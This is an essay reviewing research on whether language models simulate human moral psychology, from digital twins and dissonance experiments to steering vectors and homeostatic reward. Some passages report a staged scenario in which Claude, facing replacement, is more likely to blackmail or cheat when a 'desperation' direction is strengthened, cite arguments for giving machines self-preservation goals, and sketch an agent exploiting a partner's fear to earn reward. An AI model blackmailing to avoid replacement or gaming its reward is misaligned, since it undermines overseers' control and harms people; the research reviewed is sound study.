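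Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this by making small wording changes to 30 of the scenarios that changed their meaning. In one, a person "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48. The rating from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, went from −3.90 to −3.82.

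| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The near-perfect correlations in the first column evidently depended on familiar wording. Centaur did no better than the Llama model it came from, so training on ten million choices from experiments did not help it here. However, some of the new scenarios are very odd (one involves closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito"), and the 374 participants disagreed more about them than about the originals.

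These models are also old. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 date from mid-2024. A leading model from late 2026 would very probably notice the difference between shaming and shaving, so the study is poor evidence for the general claim in its title. Its method is still good, because a model that has learned people's reasons should change its prediction when those reasons change, even if the wording of the sentence barely does.

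### The same verdict with different motives

A September 2026 study by Wu and Dreher, which doesn't depend on odd wording, tested how people and models judge a physician who knows about a fraud. Depending on the version, the physician, Dr Bauer, either keeps silent or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Each participant read one version and rated how much Bauer wanted to do the right thing, help others, gain personally or harm others, then rated Bauer's character. Five models answered the same questions 200 times per version, each time in the role of a German of a given age and gender.

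The models ranked the four versions much as people did. In the smaller human sample, of 125 people, the correlations for character were between 0.90 and 0.95. Each correlation compares only four averages, so it can be high even when a model misses a difference that people see. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 while rating the silent physician and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08), although people strongly preferred the latter.

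The motives differed most when Bauer went to the newspaper.

| Rating of Bauer, from 1 to 6 | People | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to do the right thing | 4.08 | 4.89–5.90 |
| Wanted to help others | 2.80 | 3.04–5.16 |
| Wanted to gain personally | 3.56 | 1.70–2.32 |
| Wanted to harm others | 3.68 | 1.32–2.63 |
| Good character | 3.38 | 3.71–4.55 |

People's average ratings of Bauer were above the midpoint of 3.5 for duty, self-interest and hostility, so as a group they saw thoroughly mixed motives. The models described Bauer as dutiful and hardly hostile. In every row, the human average lies outside the range of all five models. The averages don't prove that individual participants thought Bauer was torn, but either way the models missed much of the participants' suspicion.

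Perceived hostility was also less strongly linked to the models' ratings of Bauer's character. Human participants who rated Bauer's hostility one point higher tended to rate Bauer's character about 0.14 points lower, after controlling for the version of the story and the other motives. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. A manager who asked such a model how staff would react to a leak might correctly learn that they would think better of the leaker than of someone who kept quiet, but not that many would suspect revenge.

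The study used only one scenario, and only about 30 people in the smaller sample read each version. However, the larger sample of 742 gave similar ratings for the newspaper version, with 3.49 for duty and 3.74 for hostility. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the best available. Gemini gave the highest possible rating to all three statements about duty in 71% of its answers, which leaves little room for its ratings to show subtle differences. Wu and Dreher don't know why the models' ratings were so charitable. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, since it tends to make models worse at predicting people, but the study did not include base models.

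### Predicting one person

Most of these results concern averages, but Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to predict individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), these agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent at this level gets 68% right.

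Agents can reach a figure like this while predicting individuals poorly. One question asked whether a college should fire a teacher who is a communist. The agents were right 67% of the time, again 85% of the rate at which people matched their own answers, but the correlation between agents' and people's answers was only 0.20. When most people agree, an agent can be right fairly often by giving everyone the common answer. The correlation was higher, at 0.72, for whether people still lived where they had at sixteen, which a long interview about someone's life would usually reveal.

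A *digital twin* is a model that imitates a particular person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published the answers of over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions so that others could build twins of them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They compared twins that had all of a person's earlier answers with simulations that had less information.

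| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts, such as age, income and politics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Using hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by just over 0.01 compared with using no information about that person. It improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied too little.

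A small example shows how these findings are consistent. Suppose 100 workers rate their willingness to report a friend from 1 to 7, and 25 answer 3, 50 answer 4 and 25 answer 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone gets the average exactly right and has an accuracy of 0.917, although it does not distinguish between workers. Now suppose a second model predicts the same mix of answers as the workers gave, but assigns them to workers at random. It gets both the average and the variety right, yet its accuracy is only 0.875. This measure of accuracy can therefore favour a model that predicts the same answer for everyone.

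Correlations can also mislead, because there are two ways to calculate them. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether people who gave high answers had digital twins that did too. They note that Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation by taking one person at a time and comparing answers across questions. Nearly everyone considers murder worse than lateness, so a model that rates murder worse will correlate well with any given person's answers, even with no information about that person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measures the two correlations separately for this reason.

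The match is weak partly because people's answers are noisy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) points out that this noise limits how well any twin can match them. If the correlation between people's answers on two occasions is 0.7, even perfect knowledge of their lasting tendencies would give a correlation of only about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) with one set of answers, though that is still far above 0.197. Better twins may be possible, since Peng and colleagues tested mainly one way of building them. But Binz and colleagues, in their later study of post-training, also found that personal details barely helped, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

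Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared a small specialised model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On opinion surveys, the three models scored between 81% and 84% for predicting the direction in which groups differ, compared with 77% for a statistical model that used demographic data. On new questions, researchers would have to change about 3% to 5% of the simulated answers to match the distribution of real answers.

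### When one person's motives conflict

None of these studies followed individuals through repeated choices while varying the strength of two opposed motives. The Moral Machine sets one consideration against another, but the people in the car are strangers and the person answering has nothing at stake. Economic games come closer, because a player may want both to keep money and to be fair. Binz and colleagues report how well Centaur predicted choices in these games, but not whether it tracked the motives behind them. Wu and Dreher's participants judged someone else's motives.

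The available data makes a better test difficult. Centaur's training data contains many choices by each participant, but each person's choices come from a single experiment. Oh and Gobet note that neither this dataset nor its larger successor, Psych-201, includes the same person's choices across different tasks. The data behind the digital twins covers hundreds of different questions per person, but with few repetitions.

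Some evidence suggests that models would do badly on a better test. Wu and Dreher cite a comparison covering 156 experiments, in which models reproduced simple effects more reliably than *interactions*, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Conflicts between motives often appear as interactions. For example, the essays in Waytz and colleagues' follow-up changed answers about friends but hardly changed those about strangers. A model could learn that people protect friends and that praising justice encourages reporting, but still fail to predict how the two combine.

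Even a perfect score would not identify the mechanism behind people's choices. In Oh and Gobet's tests, models of very different sizes reached nearly the same loss on familiar experiments, so we cannot tell from the loss which of them, if any, works as people do. Oh and Gobet say the models "commit to no architecture and no mechanism" and treat them as estimates of how predictable people are. Binz and colleagues found more direct evidence. Centaur's internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of 94 people playing one of the games, although Centaur's training included no brain data. This suggests that Centaur represents more of what matters to a player, but it could still use that information differently from people.

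Prediction can still help researchers find a mechanism in people. In one experiment that Binz and colleagues analysed, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed the rule that people count the favourable ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Among the choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, the researchers found that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. They replaced the rule with one that weighs the number of favourable ratings together with the experts' reliability. The new rule fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and its workings are easy to read. The same method might show whether workers weigh loyalty against fairness or follow a simple rule about friends, though it would not show whether Centaur does either.

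## Whether models show human contradictions in their own conduct

When a model has to decide for itself, it may act like a person because of opposed motives, imitation or sensitivity to wording. Suppose a company has a model check invoices, and the model says nothing about the false ones from a long-standing colleague. Perhaps something in it that works like loyalty outweighed something that works like fairness. Perhaps it wrote what a loyal character in a story would do. Or perhaps the instructions included the question "Will you report this?", and the model tends to answer no to most questions.

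### An essay about Putin

People tend to bring their opinions into line with what they have done. A worker who helped hide a theft might come to think it was not so serious. Psychologists call the discomfort behind such changes *cognitive dissonance*, after Leon Festinger's 1957 theory. In the classic experiment, people write an essay against their own view, either under orders or after a polite request that seems to leave them free to refuse. The theory predicts that their view will shift mainly when they felt free to refuse, because those who were ordered to write the essay can explain it by the order.

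Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the larger of their two studies, with 900 conversations, the model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one for comparison. The researchers either assigned the kind of essay or told the model that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin on four seven-point scales. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

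| Essay | Under orders | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Neutral | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.759 | 2.322 |

Writing the essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings of Putin whether or not the model chose which side to argue, but the gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was about a third larger with free choice. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that, on the original scale, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to praise him than after choosing to criticise him. It also reports replications with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. To check whether better essays explained the difference, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays for quality and positivity. Allowing for these ratings hardly reduced the effect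 of choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first, smaller study, which did not vary choice. In some runs they put an essay in the user's message instead of having the model write one, and the ratings still shifted. A model that has only read an essay has no decision to justify, so a general tendency to continue in the tone of the preceding text could explain the shift that appears even when the model is ordered to write the essay. That shift is about three quarters of the total.

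That tendency does not explain why free choice adds the remaining quarter. Cummins and colleagues answer that small changes to a prompt often have odd effects on models, which is true but would be consistent with almost any result. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they never took their results as a sign of sentience, and they present new data that they think invalidate the criticism. A useful test would combine the two designs by telling the model that a stranger had freely chosen to write the essay, then asking for the model's own rating of Putin. If choice still increased the shift by the same amount, the effect would not depend on the model's own decision.

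The human effect is in doubt. A team led by David Vaidis repeated the essay experiment with people and found no significant difference between those who had a free choice and those who did not. *When replication fails* describes this as the largest attempt of its kind across several laboratories, and discusses whether the procedure made people feel free. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), writing for the same team, add that a test of one procedure can't refute the whole theory. Even so, GPT-4o matched the textbook account of the experiment better than those participants did. This is evidence for imitation, because the large amount of psychology in the model's training data includes the claim that free choice strengthens the effect. Lehr told Harvard that language isn't known to carry dissonance the way it carries prejudice about groups, but a model could have learned the expected result from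 textbooks, which have described these experiments for decades.

### Famous experiments without their names

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether models show well-known psychological effects only when the prompt names the experiment. One experiment was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. Real participants go along with the group a little over a third of the time. The experiment is closer to the worker's conflict than the essay is, because the participant's wish to be right conflicts with the wish to fit in.

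Bose presented Asch's conformity task both as a replication of Asch's experiment and as a routine exercise, and also tested a version that replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described the line task as routine. When the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the group 83% of the time with lines and 39% with invented symbols. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in any version.

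In some transcripts, gpt-oss-120B gave the right answer and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway. The model probably wasn't torn, even though these transcripts alone might suggest it, because the same social pressure had no effect in the routine version. Bose warns that the name may have worked as an instruction to conform, which would be another form of imitation.

Personality prompts complicate the result. Bose added a sentence describing the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, and also named the experiment. Llama 3.3 70B then conformed 46% of the time when the task used lines but only 4% when it used invented symbols, as expected if it was recalling a famous study. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 97% and 86%, so its conformity did not depend on familiar material. However, telling a model that it values group harmony comes close to asking it to conform.

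Bose tested other effects only in gpt-oss-120B, where they followed different patterns. The model showed no sunk-cost effect, the human tendency to continue a failing project because of what it has already cost. An irrelevant number had no influence on its estimates of real quantities but almost completely determined its estimates of invented ones, which may be reasonable when the number is the only information available. A model that had copied human psychology as a whole would not pick up some biases and lack others. None of Bose's five completed experiments tested dissonance, but the same disguises would suit the essay study well.

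### Doing nothing and saying no

*Omission bias* is people's tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from a failure to act. It could easily contribute to the worker's silence. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger version in models. They compared 285 Americans with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a post-trained Llama 3.1 on 22 realistic problems. In moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, the models usually recommended doing nothing and did so more often than people did.

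Cheung and colleagues confirmed this with 474 further participants and also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Such a model says no when asked whether to leave the call to help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Both biases appeared again in a study with 491 people that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

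People don't have the "no" bias, so it is hard to explain as a copy of human motivation. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the chatbot but not in the base model or in Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments. In this model family, at least, both biases probably came from post-training, including the one that looked like an exaggerated human weakness.

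The models also differed from people by more often choosing the good of a group over self-interest, for example when deciding whether to save water in a drought. Edward O. Wilson thought a similar conflict was central to human nature. The obvious reason for the difference is that a model has nothing to gain by using the water. Raters may also have preferred generous answers during post-training, and the study can't separate these causes.

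*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures omission bias more precisely, using two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the model says to, and in the second, the friend will kill it unless the model intervenes. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so it is choosing inaction rather than a particular outcome. The table shows how often models from three families did this.

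| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The larger models were more consistent in every family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 6.3%, but it made the opposite mistake in 22.7% of cases, choosing to act in both versions. Lee and colleagues didn't test people on these dilemmas, so the rates don't show which models respond most like people.

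They had selected the 218 dilemmas from a set of 657 because simulated followers of five moral philosophies disagreed about them. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on random samples of the full set. This pattern fits two explanations. An agent with opposed motives might well hesitate most over hard cases, and a model with no clear preference between two outcomes would fall back on a habit such as saying no.

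### What a yes-or-no question measures

When a model answers "no", it gives a verdict, produces a particular word and picks an option in a particular position. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by asking ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models a total of 1.35 million questions about 20 dilemmas, each put in many equivalent forms. Someone who approves of an action should say yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?", and the order of the options shouldn't change either answer.

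For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that the form of the question had no influence. This implies a bias of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, measures the model's pull towards the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, measures its pull towards the last option. Its preference for either verdict, as distinct from the word, was close to zero. When the model could reason before answering, its overall bias was 0.70 closer to zero.

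GPT-5.6 Luna's yes-or-no answers showed almost no overall bias (−0.08) when it answered without reasoning. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it favoured affirmative verdicts by 0.42, the largest such effect in the study. It would have ranked among the most consistent models in a test that only reversed the question. Oh and Demberg (2025) had earlier found, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that moral answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

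Wording does not explain everything, though. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. The models committed to one course of action 97.5% of the time, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. These decisions matched the models' detailed ratings of the same dilemmas well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So the models had fairly stable leanings that yes-or-no questions obscured. These results are consistent with either two motives of unequal strength or a single rule.

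### Principles, reported motivation and choices

In people, a gap between principle and conduct is often a sign of opposed motives. A worker who sincerely believes in honesty may still lie to keep a friend. In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for a similar gap, which they called moral hypocrisy. They gave the models one questionnaire about which considerations matter morally in the abstract and another about how wrong particular acts were. The models were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but their general principles did not match their particular judgements.

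"Hypocrisy" is a strong word for this, because the study had no act to compare with the models' principles. A human hypocrite also usually gains something by breaking a principle, while these models gained nothing by answering either questionnaire. The two questionnaires ask different kinds of question, and Huang found that format alone can change a model's answer to the same dilemma. Both models are also very old now.

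In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying conduct by asking five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. The models gave high ratings to explaining computer code and low ratings to counting from 1 to 1 billion. They gave similar ratings when asked again (an average correlation of 0.88).

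The ratings also predicted choices. In separate sessions, the researchers offered each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to choose one and do it. When a model made the same choice twice, the task it chose had scored about 12 points higher on average than the one it rejected. But the researchers stopped each model once it had named its choice, so a model never had to give up anything for its preferred task. When models did carry out tasks, another language model judged how much effort they appeared to make and the overall quality of the result. The models' ratings correlated moderately with both effort (0.31 to 0.44) and quality (0.33 to 0.41).

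These correlations may partly reflect the tasks. Nobody can count to a billion in one answer, so the impossibility of the task could explain both a low rating and a poor result. The researchers therefore also varied a short introduction while keeping the task the same. When the introduction said that the task was probably too hard and that there was no point in trying, the models reported less motivation and did worse work, but that introduction is nearly an instruction to do less. Encouragement, promises of money and threats consistently raised reported motivation but improved the work only sometimes. We would start to doubt a person who regularly claimed to be keener without working any harder.

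The models' reports of their own motivation suggest that they reflected a human point of view. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. Participants expected people, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, yet the models reported high motivation for it. Across the 60 tasks, the models' reports correlated slightly more with participants' expectations about humans (0.47) than with their expectations about AI (0.39).

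The study supports the modest claim that a model's reports give some indication of what it will choose. It provides less evidence about contradictions, because the researchers mostly strengthened or weakened one motive at a time. A better test would set two strong motives against each other, for example by offering a model a task it rates highly that would also get a colleague into trouble.

### Finding a direction and changing it

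Researchers can also look for motives inside a model. At each layer, a network's activity is a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about loyalty tend to produce points further along a particular line than other texts do, the network represents something about loyalty in that *direction*.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, searched 14 models for directions that correspond to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns of a psychological theory called Moral Foundations Theory. The models were seven base models and their post-trained versions. For each concern, the researchers used about 200 short scenarios, recorded the network's activity *h* at the last token of each, and calculated

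*v* = (average *h* for loyalty scenarios) − (average *h* for the other scenarios).

They then scaled *v* to length 1. The product *v* · *h* measures how far the activity *h* for a new text lies in that direction. To change the model's behaviour, they added α*v* to *h* while the model was running, with a negative α weakening the concern.

Suppose a network's activity consists of only two numbers, which average (4, 3) for loyalty scenarios and (1, −1) for the others. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activity (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding three times *v* changes its activity to (3.8, 3.4) and its score to 5, and the rest of the network continues from the changed activity.

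Yu and colleagues found usable directions for all five concerns in all seven base models. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The directions did separate the posts, though often only slightly. Separation was typically weakest for loyalty, at about a quarter of the spread of the scores. Post-training made care stand out more in the small Llama model but blurred all five concerns in the smallest Qwen model. Since the base models already had the directions, the models must have learned them mainly from human text.

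Changing the directions also changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, which rose or fell roughly in proportion to α in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. This is better evidence than most behavioural results because the researchers changed the model's activity but not the question, so wording can't explain the shift. It also suggests that loyalty and fairness are at least partly separate inside these models, as they would have to be to contradict each other.

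But a questionnaire doesn't measure conduct. A novelist also needs separate ideas of loyalty and fairness to write a convincing friend. Adding to the loyalty direction may only make a model write as a character who values loyalty. A model can represent moral concerns and still misjudge motives, as models did with the physician who reported a fraud to newspapers.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic studied how emotion concepts affect the conduct of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found directions in the model's activations that represent many emotions, and changed the strength of those directions. Strengthening desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a staged scenario and to cheat on programming tasks, while strengthening calm made it less likely to do either. The researchers describe the model as having "functional emotions" but do not claim that it feels anything.

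The blackmail scenario comes closest to a conflict of motives inside a model. The model plays an assistant that is about to lose its place and could prevent this by doing something it normally refuses to do. Strengthening one influence changed the model's decision, much as fear might change the worker's. However, the emotion directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, which may be another character's. They don't amount to a lasting mood, whereas the worker's fear of the friend is still there the next morning.

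### Telling the explanations apart

A better experiment would give an agent a history with a partner and a decision to make about that partner. For example, an accounting agent could work for several simulated weeks with another agent that repeatedly helps it, then find that its partner has made false entries. It would either send a report or not, instead of answering a yes-or-no question. The same agent would have to face several such decisions with its memory intact, because separate conversations could produce some loyal characters and some strict ones rather than one torn between loyalty and strictness. The experimenters would then change one thing at a time.

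| Change | If opposed motives are at work | If the agent imitates familiar stories | If wording decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger fraud or a longer partnership | Reports become steadily more or less likely | The same, where stories show the pattern | No consistent change |
| The same facts in different words | Little change | Little change | Large change |
| The same conflict in an unfamiliar setting | The trade-off remains | The trade-off weakens or disappears | No consistent pattern |
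| A weaker loyalty direction | More reports about partners, but not about strangers | No such difference if the agent follows a single rule | No such difference |

The unfamiliar setting could be two programs that share computing time, one of which secretly takes more than its share. The description would not mention friends, theft or whistleblowers. If the agent still protected an old partner in small matters but reported it in large ones, a memorised plot would not explain its behaviour well.

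An agent that learned everything from human stories could still get the results in the "opposed motives" column. Imitation would then explain where its motives came from, just as growing up in a family helps explain a person's, and would be consistent with the agent having them. The experiment could rule out a narrower explanation, in which the agent follows a familiar plot without anything that works as loyalty or fairness.

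Researchers have already done most of the parts separately. Bose disguised famous experiments and moved them to unfamiliar settings. Lee and colleagues varied the wording, as did Huang, and Yu and colleagues strengthened and weakened the loyalty direction. None of these studies combined the parts or gave an agent a partner it had reason to protect.

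## Giving a machine drives of its own, and whether that would make it safer

An AI accounting agent would have a reason to protect a long-standing partner if it needed something from that partner. A human worker needs company, an income and somebody to phone in a crisis, and a friend can help with all three. A language model that writes as a loyal colleague needs none of them. Some researchers therefore want to build machines with needs, while others think the safest machine would have very few.

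### What copied behaviour may lack

Human needs rise and fall. A worker who skipped lunch is more irritable at three o'clock than at one, and eating fixes it. A model can write that it is starving, and may then write irritably because irritable text often follows such a remark. But nothing in the model is depleted as it works, and its hunger exists only in the text, so it disappears if the user deletes the remark.

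People also have bodies that can fail. The worker fears losing the job because it pays for rent and food. When an operator switches off one copy of a model, a conversation ends, but the same network can start again on another computer.

Reward also keeps shaping a person's desires throughout life. The worker's fondness for the friend changes a little with every lunch. Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, so a deployed agent can keep notes about a partner, but working with that partner doesn't change the network. This is current practice, and a developer could choose to continue training after release.

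This suggests looking for failures of copied loyalty in cases where a person's state would have changed what they did but no text mentions that state. It doesn't prove that copied loyalty is unreliable.

### Reward as a return to balance

Living things keep their temperature, water, blood sugar and so on within the limits that allow them to survive, a process biologists call *homeostasis*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it to explain what reward is. They describe the body's state as a list of quantities, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, each with a target, *h*\*. The total need, *D*, is the distance of the whole body from its targets:

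*D* = (Σ |*h*\*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ᵃ)^(1/*b*).

The exponents *a* and *b* control how much large shortages count compared with small ones. With both at 2, *D* is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the total need:

reward = *D* before − *D* after.

Suppose an antelope is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, and that a meal or a drink supplies 2 units. Keramati and Gutkin's model matches how animals behave only if *a* is larger than *b* and *b* is larger than 1. Let *a* be 4 and *b* be 2. The total need is √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or 18.36. A drink lowers it to √(3⁴ + 2⁴), or 9.85, which gives a reward of 8.51. A meal lowers it only to 16.03, which gives a reward of 2.33.

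| Short of food | Short of water | Reward for a meal | Reward for a drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 8.51 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.73 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.00 | −0.85 |

The antelope should drink once and then eat. The same meal is worth more than three times as much to an antelope that isn't thirsty, which fits experiments in which one need suppresses another. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus. In the last row, drinking is mildly unpleasant because it would take the antelope past its target.

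Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent that collects as much reward as possible will keep its total need over time as low as possible, provided it values early rewards more than late ones. Without that preference, its total reward would depend only on its first and last states. An animal could nearly starve, eat enough to recover, and end with the same total reward as one that had stayed fed.

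Animals can't wait for digestion to find out what a meal was worth, so, according to the theory, they estimate it from taste. In an experiment the paper cites, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that put the same amount straight into the stomach. Saccharin makes animals overestimate a meal's worth, because it tastes like food but supplies no energy.

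The formula explains hunger and thirst well, but it resolves the conflict between them by adding both into one number, and no conflict remains after the drink. This differs from the conflict of the worker who reports a friend and still feels like a traitor a year later.

### Machines with something to lose

Engineers could give a robot such a reward by using battery charge and motor temperature in place of food and water. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* recommends this approach for future autonomous robots. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts it with curiosity rewards, which make an agent explore whatever is new. An agent that has to keep its internal state within limits has reasons to act even when there is nothing new to explore. The paper presents its biological principles as motivation for designers rather than as a blueprint.

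People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio ask whose goals these are, and answer that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect a robot that can sense danger to its existence to need feelings, or an "artificial equivalent" of them, to guide its behaviour.

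That last step is doubtful. A phone dims its screen when the battery is low, and hardly anyone thinks it feels tired. More elaborate self-regulation might be different, but anyone who argues this would have to say at what point self-regulation requires feeling.

There is better evidence that vulnerability helps a machine learn. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a neural network whose mistakes could damage its own ability to compute. When the correct labels for its data kept changing, it adapted better than an ordinary network, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This result is useful for understanding adaptability, but it has no bearing on whether such a network would care about anyone else.

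### Whether life matters to mind

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that even a well-regulated robot would lack consciousness. His book *Being You* (2021) argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive and that emotions are perceptions of how well this is going. Fear, for example, is partly the perception of a pounding heart. In later work he has argued that consciousness may depend on being alive. The same program can run on many different computers, but he thinks nobody can separate program from material in a brain, because a neuron's signalling is bound up with the chemistry that keeps the neuron alive. A computer could simulate a metabolism, but the simulation would not keep anything alive.

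Philosophers known as *functionalists* reply that a mental state is defined by what it does. Hunger is whatever state arises when energy runs low, makes food rewarding and competes with other needs. David Chalmers supports a view of this kind with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond identically. The person goes on behaving as before, and it's hard to believe that any single replacement would make feeling vanish. Seth answers that such chips may be impossible. Neurons do so much besides passing signals, including clearing their own waste, that a perfect substitute might also have to be alive.

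This dispute is mostly about whether a machine could *feel* torn. Seth could accept that a machine has separate motives of loyalty and fairness while denying that it feels anything. His argument would also apply to the machine's behavior if feeling had a function that no unfeeling mechanism could perform, but nobody has identified one.

### Ahmed in the queue

A machine with needs of its own might still be indifferent to everybody else's. Steven Byrnes explains why in *Foom & Doom 2*, using the example of watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue. You learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who queue there get some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. This information gives you a reason to join the queue only if you already like ice cream, and it gives you no reason to want Ahmed to have any.

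Knowing Ahmed's thoughts wouldn't change this. Hunters work out what an animal wants so that they can kill it. Most people do react to Ahmed. They feel sorry for him if he looks sad, or decide that only losers queue for ice cream. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives, which work so constantly that people mistake them for a natural result of understanding others. An agent that learned from a reward without such drives could learn a lot about Ahmed by watching him, as people learn about water by watching a waterfall, but it wouldn't want to do what he does.

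Byrnes concludes that if training rewards cooperation in 95% of the situations an agent meets, the agent will learn to cooperate in those but will have no reason to cooperate in the other 5%. For example, an accounting agent rewarded only for balanced books might learn that its partner fears exposure and use that fear to earn its reward.

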